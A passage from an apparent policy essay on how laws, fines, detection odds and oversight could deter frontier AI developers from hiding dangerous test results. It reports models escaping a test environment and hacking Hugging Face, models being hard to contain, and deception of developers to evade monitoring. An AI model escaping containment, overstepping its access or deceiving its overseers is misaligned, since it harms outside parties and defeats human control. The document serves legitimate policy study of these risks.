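On this evidence, Volkswagen's deletions indicate calculation and NASA's archive indicates normalized deviance. The German carmakers' notes of their meetings about fluid tanks are ambiguous. The companies may have kept them because they thought an antitrust case unlikely, or because they saw nothing wrong. The most informative test would be a case where only pay and targets changed, but after a scandal companies tend to replace managers, rewrite bonuses and increase monitoring all at once.

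### What works when nobody sees a violation

An outside test compares the product with the rule, so it works whatever the employees believe. The engineers at West Virginia University did not need to know whether anyone at Volkswagen felt guilty. But testers have to produce their own measurements. NASA's internal and external safety panels could only question the evidence that the booster team gave them. Independent safety staff therefore need access to raw data, the means to run their own tests, and a superior who is not responsible for the schedule.

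Vaughan also recommends frequent visits by regulators, who may notice what employees take for granted. She accepts that some employees will hide things more carefully.

Dissenters need protection from retaliation, but they also need someone to ask for their opinion. One engineer on the Challenger call feared a catastrophe but said nothing, because under NASA's customs he was not entitled to speak at that point. Others stayed silent because they thought they knew too little about the recent work. A law against dismissing whistleblowers would probably not have helped, but a chair who asked each engineer directly might have learned of the objections. The standard of proof also matters. NASA expected rigorous data from engineers who wanted to delay the launch, but Vaughan argues that under such uncertainty the intuition of the experts closest to the equipment should have been enough.

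Penalties can support these measures if they apply to the people who decide whether the measures are funded. An engineer may sincerely see nothing wrong with a test result, but a director can still tell whether anyone independent has checked it. Britain's reasonable-steps test for bank managers works this way.

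## Frontier AI developers: what must be disclosed, the penalties and the odds of detection

Until recently, AI companies decided for themselves which safety test results to publish. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to make some disclosures. The facts a company might want to hide are mostly about what its model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or evade its developer's control.

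### What developers must disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

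A large developer that releases a new model must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

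New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of these duties. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Act's text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident once they have reason to believe one has occurred. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI.

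The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and sets its strictest duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also demand documents or run its own tests on a model.

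Six companies have also made voluntary commitments to the US federal government. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline. Breaking a voluntary commitment does not in itself lead to a fine, but a false public statement about keeping it could breach SB 53.

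### What a breach costs

| Law | Maximum penalty | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Confidential risk summaries and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Confidential risk summaries and incident reports |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mostly outside the Act |

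Both American caps were once ten times higher. California's fell from $10 million to $1 million while SB 53 was a bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York's act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one before its final amendment, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025). That section applies only to large developers, as does New York's equivalent. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must therefore report incidents and avoid false statements, but it faces no civil penalty under these sections for failing to do so.

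The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose a large developer finds a dangerous capability and leaves it out of one public report and four quarterly summaries to the state. If each document counts as one violation, the maximum is $5 million in California and $13 million in New York. Unlike the road-safety statute that applied to Cruise, neither law sets a daily penalty for withholding a safety fact. New York charges $1,000 a day only for failing to file a registration statement or to correct false information in it, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

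The European maximum is much larger for a big company. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can impose such a fine on a developer that gives it incorrect or misleading information, refuses it access to a model, or breaches the main duties.

It is unclear whether any developer has paid a penalty under these laws. New York's law is not yet in force, California's is less than a year old, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Volkswagen based its estimate of a likely fine on the largest that had been imposed under the Clean Air Act. Until there is a comparable case in AI, a developer can base its estimate on little except the statutory maximum.

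### Models that stay inside the company

Developers must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to others. For models kept in-house, SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, whereas in New York the regulator must agree to it. Large developers' public frameworks must also explain how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

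An earlier version of the California bill would have made the internal assessments public. Legislators replaced this with confidential summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers also have to summarise only the assessments they carry out, so a developer can avoid reporting on a particular danger by not testing an internal model for it. It may be breaking its own framework, though, if it promised to run the test. Arlen and Kraakman described the same incentive in companies that avoid internal audits.

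The European duties mostly begin when a provider puts a model on the EU market. The Act's preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

These limits matter because the strongest models may not be on sale. Axios (2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) reported in November that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

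The Axios article does not show that either company concealed anything unlawfully. A company can legally keep a model unreleased, and both companies may have described these problems fully in their confidential summaries. Outsiders cannot check, because they have no right to see the summaries.

### Why a capability leaves fewer traces than exhaust gas

Investigators looking for hidden AI capabilities have none of the advantages that helped engineers catch Volkswagen. The engineers attached measuring equipment to the exhausts of ordinary cars and drove them. They could get the cars without asking the company, the pollutant came out whenever the engine ran, and the law set a limit in grams to compare it with.

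An unreleased model is a file on the developer's computers, and outsiders cannot buy a copy. A released model may show a dangerous ability only in response to certain requests, and the developer can filter its answers. An evaluator who finds no dangerous ability may have asked in the wrong way, so a negative test is weaker evidence than a clean exhaust reading. The law also sets no numerical limit, and each developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its framework.

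*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could detect AI research forbidden under an international ban. Scher concludes that data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, though even these can be small. He cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight high-end chips provide. Testing an idea at full scale takes far more, which makes the work easier to notice.

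Scher was partly concerned with secret projects whose existence nobody suspects. California's task is easier because it knows who the large developers are. But an outside observer who sees a data centre can tell only that the company is training something, not what the resulting model can do. The useful evidence is in test results, experiment logs and messages, nearly all of which are inside the company. Researchers benefit from writing things down, so an inspector with a warrant would probably find written records.

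Sometimes even the developer does not know that an incident has occurred. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that has not noticed the deception is not concealing it, so a larger fine would help only by encouraging the developer to look harder.

### Published reports and outside tests

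Published reports let outsiders compare a developer's claims with its earlier promises and with the behaviour of the released model. For example, a researcher who gets a model to do something its report rules out has evidence of a false statement, or at least of a poor test. The reports are much less useful for detecting an omission that nobody can test. Developers can also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what they removed and why.

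Outside evaluators who run their own tests can discover what a company has left out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), recommended third-party evaluation and legal protection for evaluators because the industry was systematically opaque in important areas. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties, but does not guarantee them access to raw results or an unfiltered version of the model. Evaluators who depend on the company for access also have a reason not to offend it.

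Auditors have a similar problem, since the company that hires them, as Enron hired Arthur Andersen, can usually replace them. In September 2026 California passed a law to certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks and recommend improvements. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the law as setting standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), Connecticut and Virginia also have state-recognised auditing frameworks.

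Auditors could raise the odds of detection a lot if they were allowed to choose and run tests without notice, but reading the company's summaries adds little. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done with inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Resident auditors could see a worrying result before anyone had summarised it.

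### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

For an unreleased model, employees are probably the best source of information, because few other people know the evidence exists. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, which makes it harder for a board to claim ignorance.

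SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. An engineer who finds a hidden test result while working on something else may therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards.

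SB 53's remedies for whistleblowers are also modest. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) describes them as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees, although an employee may have further remedies under other laws. The law offers no award like those the Securities and Exchange Commission pays. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

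A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell protected criticism from a breach of confidentiality. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

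The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The published accounts do not establish whether OpenAI unlawfully concealed anything or unlawfully retaliated against the researchers. Developers have good reasons to control sensitive information, since a careless disclosure could help a competitor or an attacker. But outside evaluators often need employees to explain what a model did and which tests to run. If employees fear dismissal for saying too much, evaluators will learn less, even if these three dismissals were justified.

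SB 53's special protection might not help in such a case. It covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate the problem, but not disclosures to an independent evaluator or a journalist.

### Incidents and leaks

An accident can reveal a capability that no report mentioned. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI itself disclosed the hack, although no disclosure rule required it to.

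Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most incidents the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer, but this does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. Legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. A report may therefore come after people have been hurt, as the discovery of MCAS's wider role did at Boeing.

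OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it. It wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. On November 18, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

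OpenAI's disclosure of the hack is some evidence that a developer will reveal embarrassing facts without a legal threat. But OpenAI may have expected the facts to come out anyway, because the hack had a victim outside the company that could examine its own computer systems. A dangerous result in a closed test has no outside victim who could discover it.

Leaks to journalists can reach the public quickly, but they tend to describe a general problem rather than a particular test. The Axios article, for instance, could give a regulator a reason to ask questions, but it would not prove that any document was false. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, though the Office of Emergency Services only has to review reports from developers.

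Nobody has a good estimate of the overall odds of detection. The one-in-three figure for accounting fraud is probably too high for a model used only inside the company, because customers and independent researchers cannot examine it. Suppose a released model has a hidden capability, and outside researchers have a 15 percent chance of exposing it, customers 10 percent and employees 10 percent. If these chances are independent, the combined chance is 31 percent. If the company keeps the model to itself, only the employees' 10 percent remains, and the deterrence multiplier rises from about 3 to 10.

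### Do the small caps matter?

Critics argue that legislators conceded too much. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes SB 53 as weakened by industry lobbying. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said after the Hugging Face hack that the governor should have signed his broader 2024 bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. SB 53 is also likely to be hard to enforce. The Attorney General must prove that a statement was materially misleading or that a company violated its own framework, which is harder to prove if the framework is vague. The company holds most of the evidence, and a successful case brings at most $1 million per violation.

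Supporters think the law works mainly through disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It would also hold developers to their own safety commitments. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices while producing evidence that governments can check and use for later laws, but they accept that California still needs better evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. One contributor to the paper has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the office that receives developers' reports.

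Evidence from other industries gives limited support to the argument that a developer could lose customers, investors and staff over a false safety report, whatever the fine. Companies that deceived investors lost far more from damage to their reputations than from legal penalties, but companies that harmed outsiders lost little or nothing beyond their legal costs. A developer that hides a model's unreliability from paying customers resembles the companies that deceived investors. One that hides a model's usefulness to a weapon-maker may be more like those that harmed outsiders, because most of the potential victims are not customers.

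A developer's reputation also suffers only from what the public can see. California keeps incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risks confidential. From January 2027 the state will publish annual reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints, but it must aggregate and anonymize the information, so customers and investors will not learn from these reports which developers were involved.

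## What penalty would deter a very valuable AI developer

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September 2026. That is about $128,000 a minute, so California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, equals roughly eight minutes of sales. Even a small fine can deter a company that would gain very little by concealing, so the penalty has to be compared with the gain, which is hard to estimate for an AI developer.

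### What concealment could be worth

A developer that hides a dangerous test result can profit in two ways. It avoids a delay, so it earns revenue sooner, and it may improve its chance of finishing ahead of its rivals. In symbols,

G = Δ × W + R,

where W is how much more the company would be worth as market leader than as a follower, Δ is the increase in its chance of leading, and R is the extra income from avoiding delay.

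R is probably the smaller part. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic recently delayed pre-training its next model, the first large stage of building it, by six weeks. The company's revenue had grown by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a six-week delay had pushed back all of that growth, Anthropic would have lost about $2.5 billion in sales over the quarter, or about $370 million in profit at its adjusted operating margin of 15 percent.

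W could be far larger. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, November 19, 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI was raising money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

These valuations fit two different estimates of W. If the leader is worth $500 billion more than the runner-up, each percentage point in the chance of leading is worth $5 billion. But investors may expect one company to take nearly everything, without knowing which one. A $3 trillion prize, with a 58 percent chance for Anthropic and 42 percent for OpenAI, would produce the same two valuations, and each percentage point would then be worth $30 billion. Both estimates are rough because they leave out other contenders, such as Google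 and SpaceX, and are based on comparing a stock-market price with a private funding round.

Nobody has measured Δ, the effect of hiding one test result on a developer's chance of leading. For many results it must be close to zero, because the company could fix the problem in a few days. It would be larger for a result that forced the company to retrain a model or keep it off the market.

### The penalties required

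Suppose concealment is worth 1 percent of a trillion-dollar company's value, or $10 billion, which lies between the two estimates for a single percentage point. The table shows how much the total sanction must exceed for this gain and three others. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any actual developer.

| Gain, as a share of a $1 trillion company | 50% chance of detection | One in three | 10% | 5% |
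|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% ($1 billion) | $2 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 1% ($10 billion) | $20 billion | $30 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| 5% ($50 billion) | $100 billion | $150 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
| 10% ($100 billion) | $200 billion | $300 billion | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |

Volkswagen's emissions scandal cost it more than €30 billion worldwide, so a $30 billion penalty has a precedent. There is no precedent for a single company paying $200 billion, which is about the total American banks paid in fines in the seven years after the 2008 financial crisis. Delay increases the penalty needed in every case. If the penalty arrives five years after the gain and the company can earn 10 percent a year in the meantime, a $30 billion penalty would have to be $48 billion.

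The European Union's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would deter Anthropic only from concealment that brought relatively small gains, though it looks better suited to a large company than a fixed cap does. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would turn over $68 billion a year, so the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A company that gained $10 billion from concealment would still come out $8 billion ahead if it were certain to be caught. If the chance of detection were one in three, the fine would deter only gains below about $680 million, or 0.04 percent of Anthropic's market value.

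The fine is so small relative to the gain because investors value Anthropic at about 26 times its annual sales. The EU's AI Act also uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which lowers the maximum fine for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Four quarters at that rate would put the maximum fine at $168 million.

A fine only has to cover the part of the sanction that other losses don't. A lasting 5 percent fall in Anthropic's share price after the discovery of a false safety report would cost its shareholders about $88 billion. At a one-in-three chance of detection, the expected loss would exceed a gain worth 1 percent of the company's value. Share prices can move that much, since Anthropic lost about $260 billion in value between its opening trade and the close that day. But investors have reacted strongly to companies that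 deceived them or their customers, and hardly at all to companies that endangered outsiders.

### When no fine is large enough

A company cannot pay more than it owns, so a fine can deter concealment only if the chance of detection, p, exceeds the gain from concealment divided by the company's wealth. For a company whose worth lies mostly in expected future profits, that wealth is roughly its market value, V. If concealment would gain the company a share s of V, p must exceed s. A gain worth 10 percent of the company requires a chance of detection above 10 percent, however high the legislature sets the maximum fine.

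If the concealment succeeds, the company is worth (1 + s) × V when it is fined, so the maximum fine is larger and the condition becomes p > s / (1 + s). This makes little difference for small gains, but for a concealment that would double the company's value, it lowers the required chance of detection from 100 percent to 50 percent.

Governments would have trouble collecting anything close to V. At the end of September, before its share sale, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about 8 percent of its later market value. If a fine could not exceed that sum, deterring a gain of 1 percent of market value would require a chance of detection above 12 percent. A gain of more than about 8 percent would exceed the fine even if detection were certain. Anthropic could sell more shares to pay a larger fine, but investors might not want to buy them for that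 purpose.

### Companies with little left to lose

The same gain in dollars is a much larger share of a weak company than of a strong one. Take the extreme case in which the winning developer is worth W and the others go bankrupt. A company that has a chance q of winning is worth q × W. If it conceals, its chance rises to q + Δ, but the government can collect a fine only if the company wins, because a bankrupt company has nothing to pay with. Even a fine that takes everything deters the company only if

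p > Δ / (q + Δ).

In each row of the table, concealment adds five percentage points to the chance of winning.

| Chance of winning honestly | Chance with concealment | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 9% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 6% | 83% |

A regulator that catches one concealment in three could deter the two stronger companies but not the two weaker ones. Inspectors should therefore give particular attention to developers that are falling behind, even though the leaders have the most capable models.

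A setback can ruin even a leading developer if it has large spending commitments. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of its sales at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Still, investors valued both companies at more than $1 trillion in November, so both had a lot to lose. The argument applies better to a developer that is about to run out of funding than to either of them.

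### Winners too powerful to punish

A developer that gets far enough ahead might be able to stop the government from punishing it without doing anything dramatic. Officials may go easy on a company if the armed forces depend on its models or if a large part of the stock market would fall with it. Alé-Chilet and colleagues suggested that European carmakers expected leniency for a similar reason.

Let p be the chance that the government discovers the concealment, and e the chance that it is still able and willing to act when it does. The chance of punishment is then p × e. If p is one in three and e is 50 percent, the company faces a one-in-six chance of punishment, and the sanction needed to offset a $10 billion gain doubles from $30 billion to $60 billion. Using an average value for e understates the problem, because e is likely to be lowest when the company has gained the most.

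Governments may also be too slow, a point Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes about political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A case as long as Volkswagen's German trials would end many generations of AI models after it began.

### Does the leader take everything?

So far the commercial lead has not lasted. OpenAI sold more than Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, but Anthropic overtook it in the second, with revenue of $11.6 billion against $6.7 billion. Falling behind evidently did not ruin OpenAI, whose revenue grew by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter, slightly faster than Anthropic's. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the growth to demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products.

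Price cuts also suggest close competition, since a developer whose customers had no alternative would have little reason to make them. Anthropic's filing says that price reductions and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. In August, Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) described both companies as increasingly locked into a price war with Chinese competitors.

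Rivals can also catch up by copying. In distillation, a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than gathering the training data itself. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) presents an economic model in which a competitor distills a leading developer's model. The copy never matches the original, but it wins the customers who care more about price than quality. A lead that competitors can partly copy is worth less, so a developer gains less by concealing something to protect it.

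This evidence is a weaker guide to what happens if AI models do most of the work of building their successors. A small lead might then grow, because the company with the best model would also have the best researcher. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Executives who believe in a decisive lead may value each percentage point at $30 billion, and whether a penalty deters them depends on that belief, even if it turns out to be wrong.

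The lower estimate of $5 billion a point is more plausible on present evidence. Even at that estimate, with a one-in-three chance of detection, a sanction would have to exceed $15 billion to deter concealment. That is more than seven times a fine of 3 percent of Anthropic's turnover.

### Penalties that grow with the gain

American courts can already fine some offenders up to twice their gain. But if a developer hid an AI test result, prosecutors would have to prove how much hiding it had improved the developer's chance of leading, which is close to impossible. A model's sales are much easier to prove, so the penalty could instead be all the revenue from the model between its release based on a false report and the day the developer corrected the report. If the model brought in half of Anthropic's sales, six months of concealment would cost $17 billion. The penalty would grow every day, so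 the company would not benefit from stalling. It would not work for a model that the company uses only internally, because that model has no sales.

Another possibility is an equity fine, which the law professor John Coffee proposed in 1981. The company pays by issuing new shares to the government, so it needs no cash, and the fine automatically reflects what investors expect the company to earn. If concealment gained Anthropic 1 percent of its value and had a one-in-three chance of being detected, offsetting that gain would require slightly more than 3 percent of its shares, worth about $52.5 billion. Anthropic would have to issue roughly 560 million new shares, fewer than the 980 million it offered in November.

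An equity fine cannot take more than the whole company, so p must still exceed s. The fine also gives the government a stake in the company it regulates. Making the shares non-voting and requiring the government to sell them within a year or two would reduce that conflict of interest.

The government could also collect the shares in advance, as a deposit that the developer recovers after several years without a violation. If the developer became very powerful, it would then have to persuade officials to return its shares, whereas it could avoid an ordinary fine just by persuading them not to collect it.

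### Suspending sales or training

When developers are racing each other, a suspension may be a better penalty than a fine. Suppose hiding a result saves a developer six weeks. If the chance of detection is one in three, a suspension would have to last more than 18 weeks to outweigh the gain, assuming that losing a week hurts the developer as much as saving one helps. The regulator does not have to know what a week's lead is worth, because the gain and the penalty are both measured in weeks. At a 5 percent chance of detection, the suspension would have to exceed 120 weeks, which might well destroy the company.

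Suspending sales is easy to check but hurts customers, who may have built their own products on the model. Suspending training spares those customers, but it is harder to enforce because a regulator has to know what the developer's computers are doing. Either suspension lets rivals gain ground while the offender waits. That is the purpose of the penalty, but officials may hesitate to impose it if those rivals are less careful or foreign.

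If a developer cannot train or release a model until an independent tester has examined it, the developer gains nothing by staying silent, just as Volkswagen gained nothing by silence while regulators refused it certificates. The limit that the developer's wealth places on penalties then matters much less. This depends on the tester finding the problem without the developer's help. If the developer can win approval with a false report, as Audi did in March 2015, the approval requirement gives it another reason to lie.

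### Making executives pay

Many executives of AI companies own shares, so concealment that raises the company's value also makes them richer. An executive with $1 billion in shares gains $10 million if concealment adds 1 percent to the price. If the law took all of those shares from an executive who had knowingly approved a false safety report, a chance of punishment just above 1 percent would be enough to deter them. Even if only one discovery in ten led to a finding against the executive, a chance of detection of about 10 percent would be enough.

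Making executives forfeit their shares would leave the company, its customers and its other shareholders mostly unharmed. It would not deter an executive whose shares were about to become worthless anyway, though the threat of prison still might. Both penalties require proof of what the executive knew, and prosecutors in the Volkswagen and Boeing cases seldom proved this for anyone senior.

### Raising the odds of detection

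If a developer stands to gain $10 billion from concealment, raising the chance of detection from 5 to 50 percent cuts the penalty needed to deter it from $200 billion to $20 billion. A higher chance of detection also helps deter companies with little left to lose, which no fine can deter when detection is unlikely.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check how a developer uses large numbers of AI chips. The three technical ones are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. The paper proposes this scheme for agreements between states, but notes that domestic regulation needs verification too.

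Suppose each of six independent methods had a 20 percent chance of exposing a violation, a figure invented for illustration. Together they would have a 74 percent chance, and a sanction of $14 billion would be enough to offset a $10 billion gain. The three methods that rely on people would together have a 49 percent chance, so the sanction would need to be about $20 billion. Those three matter most for now because Baker and colleagues think these methods could offer some assurance with little preparation, whereas a determined violator could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve several hard problems. It is unclear how well whistleblowing and interviews would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

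These methods can confirm which model a developer trained and whether the developer ran a required test. Auditors still need the freedom to design their own tests, because the methods cannot show that the required test was a good one.

### Amodei's proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a federal law that relies more on inspection and approval than on fines. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

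As Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*, developers would have to assess each frontier model from the start of training or internal use, not just before release. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would check models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Evaluators would have the same access as employees, much like the examiners who work inside large banks. The government could block a release or an internal training run, and an agency would hold back models that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh calls the combination close to "a license to train".

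In Becker's condition, the evaluators and auditors would raise the probability of detection (p), and the power to block a model would remove the gain from concealment (G). Covering internal models would close a gap in California's law, under which developers summarise only the internal assessments they choose to carry out.

VandeHei and Allen report that the speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. A small lead could not become decisive as quickly, so cheating would be less valuable. But the limit would also give developers something new to hide, because one that secretly used its new model for this during the wait would gain up to three months on every rival that obeyed. The rule therefore depends on evaluators who can see what the model is doing every day.

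Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily, including a 14-day version of the wait. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh notes that they specified no government role or enforcement. A limit without enforcement does not increase the expected sanction. Companies may still follow it for other reasons, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September.

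Amodei would keep ordinary liability for harm alongside the new rules, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit by showing that it had complied with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but says it is not enough on its own. The limit on fines also applies to liability, which supports his view. A developer could not pay for an accident that caused more damage than the company was worth.

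### The charge of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models, but that businesses running many small custom models could not absorb them.

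The arithmetic supports Karpf's argument. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.07 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but 10 percent of the revenue of a company with sales of $500 million. Executives at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits or regulation that week, but that doesn't rebut him, because they also represent very large companies. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first proposed to slow it down, and asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all.

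But Amodei's outline is for frontier AI, and the objection is much weaker if the law exempts small custom models and charges for audits in proportion to revenue. The exemption would carry a risk, because safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A company can also be right about a rule it asks for out of self-interest. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei himself warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Whether the rules restrain Anthropic or protect it depends largely on who chooses and pays the evaluators, and on whether they can report to the government without the company's permission.

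### The cost of deterring too much

Severe penalties also hurt companies that have done nothing wrong. If an honest developer faces a 1 percent chance that a court will wrongly find it guilty, a $200 billion penalty costs it $2 billion on average, while a $20 billion penalty costs it $200 million. To avoid that risk, it might delay useful products. Severe penalties give guilty companies more reason to avoid detection, too. If the penalty is $200 billion, lowering the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth up to $2 billion to a guilty developer.

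Penalties can also weaken competition. Sen and colleagues found that when regulators can detect distillation, a large enough penalty always stops it completely. But customers end up worse off, because the leading developer no longer has a cheaper competitor and can charge monopoly prices. A penalty that drove one of the few frontier developers out of business could have a similar effect.

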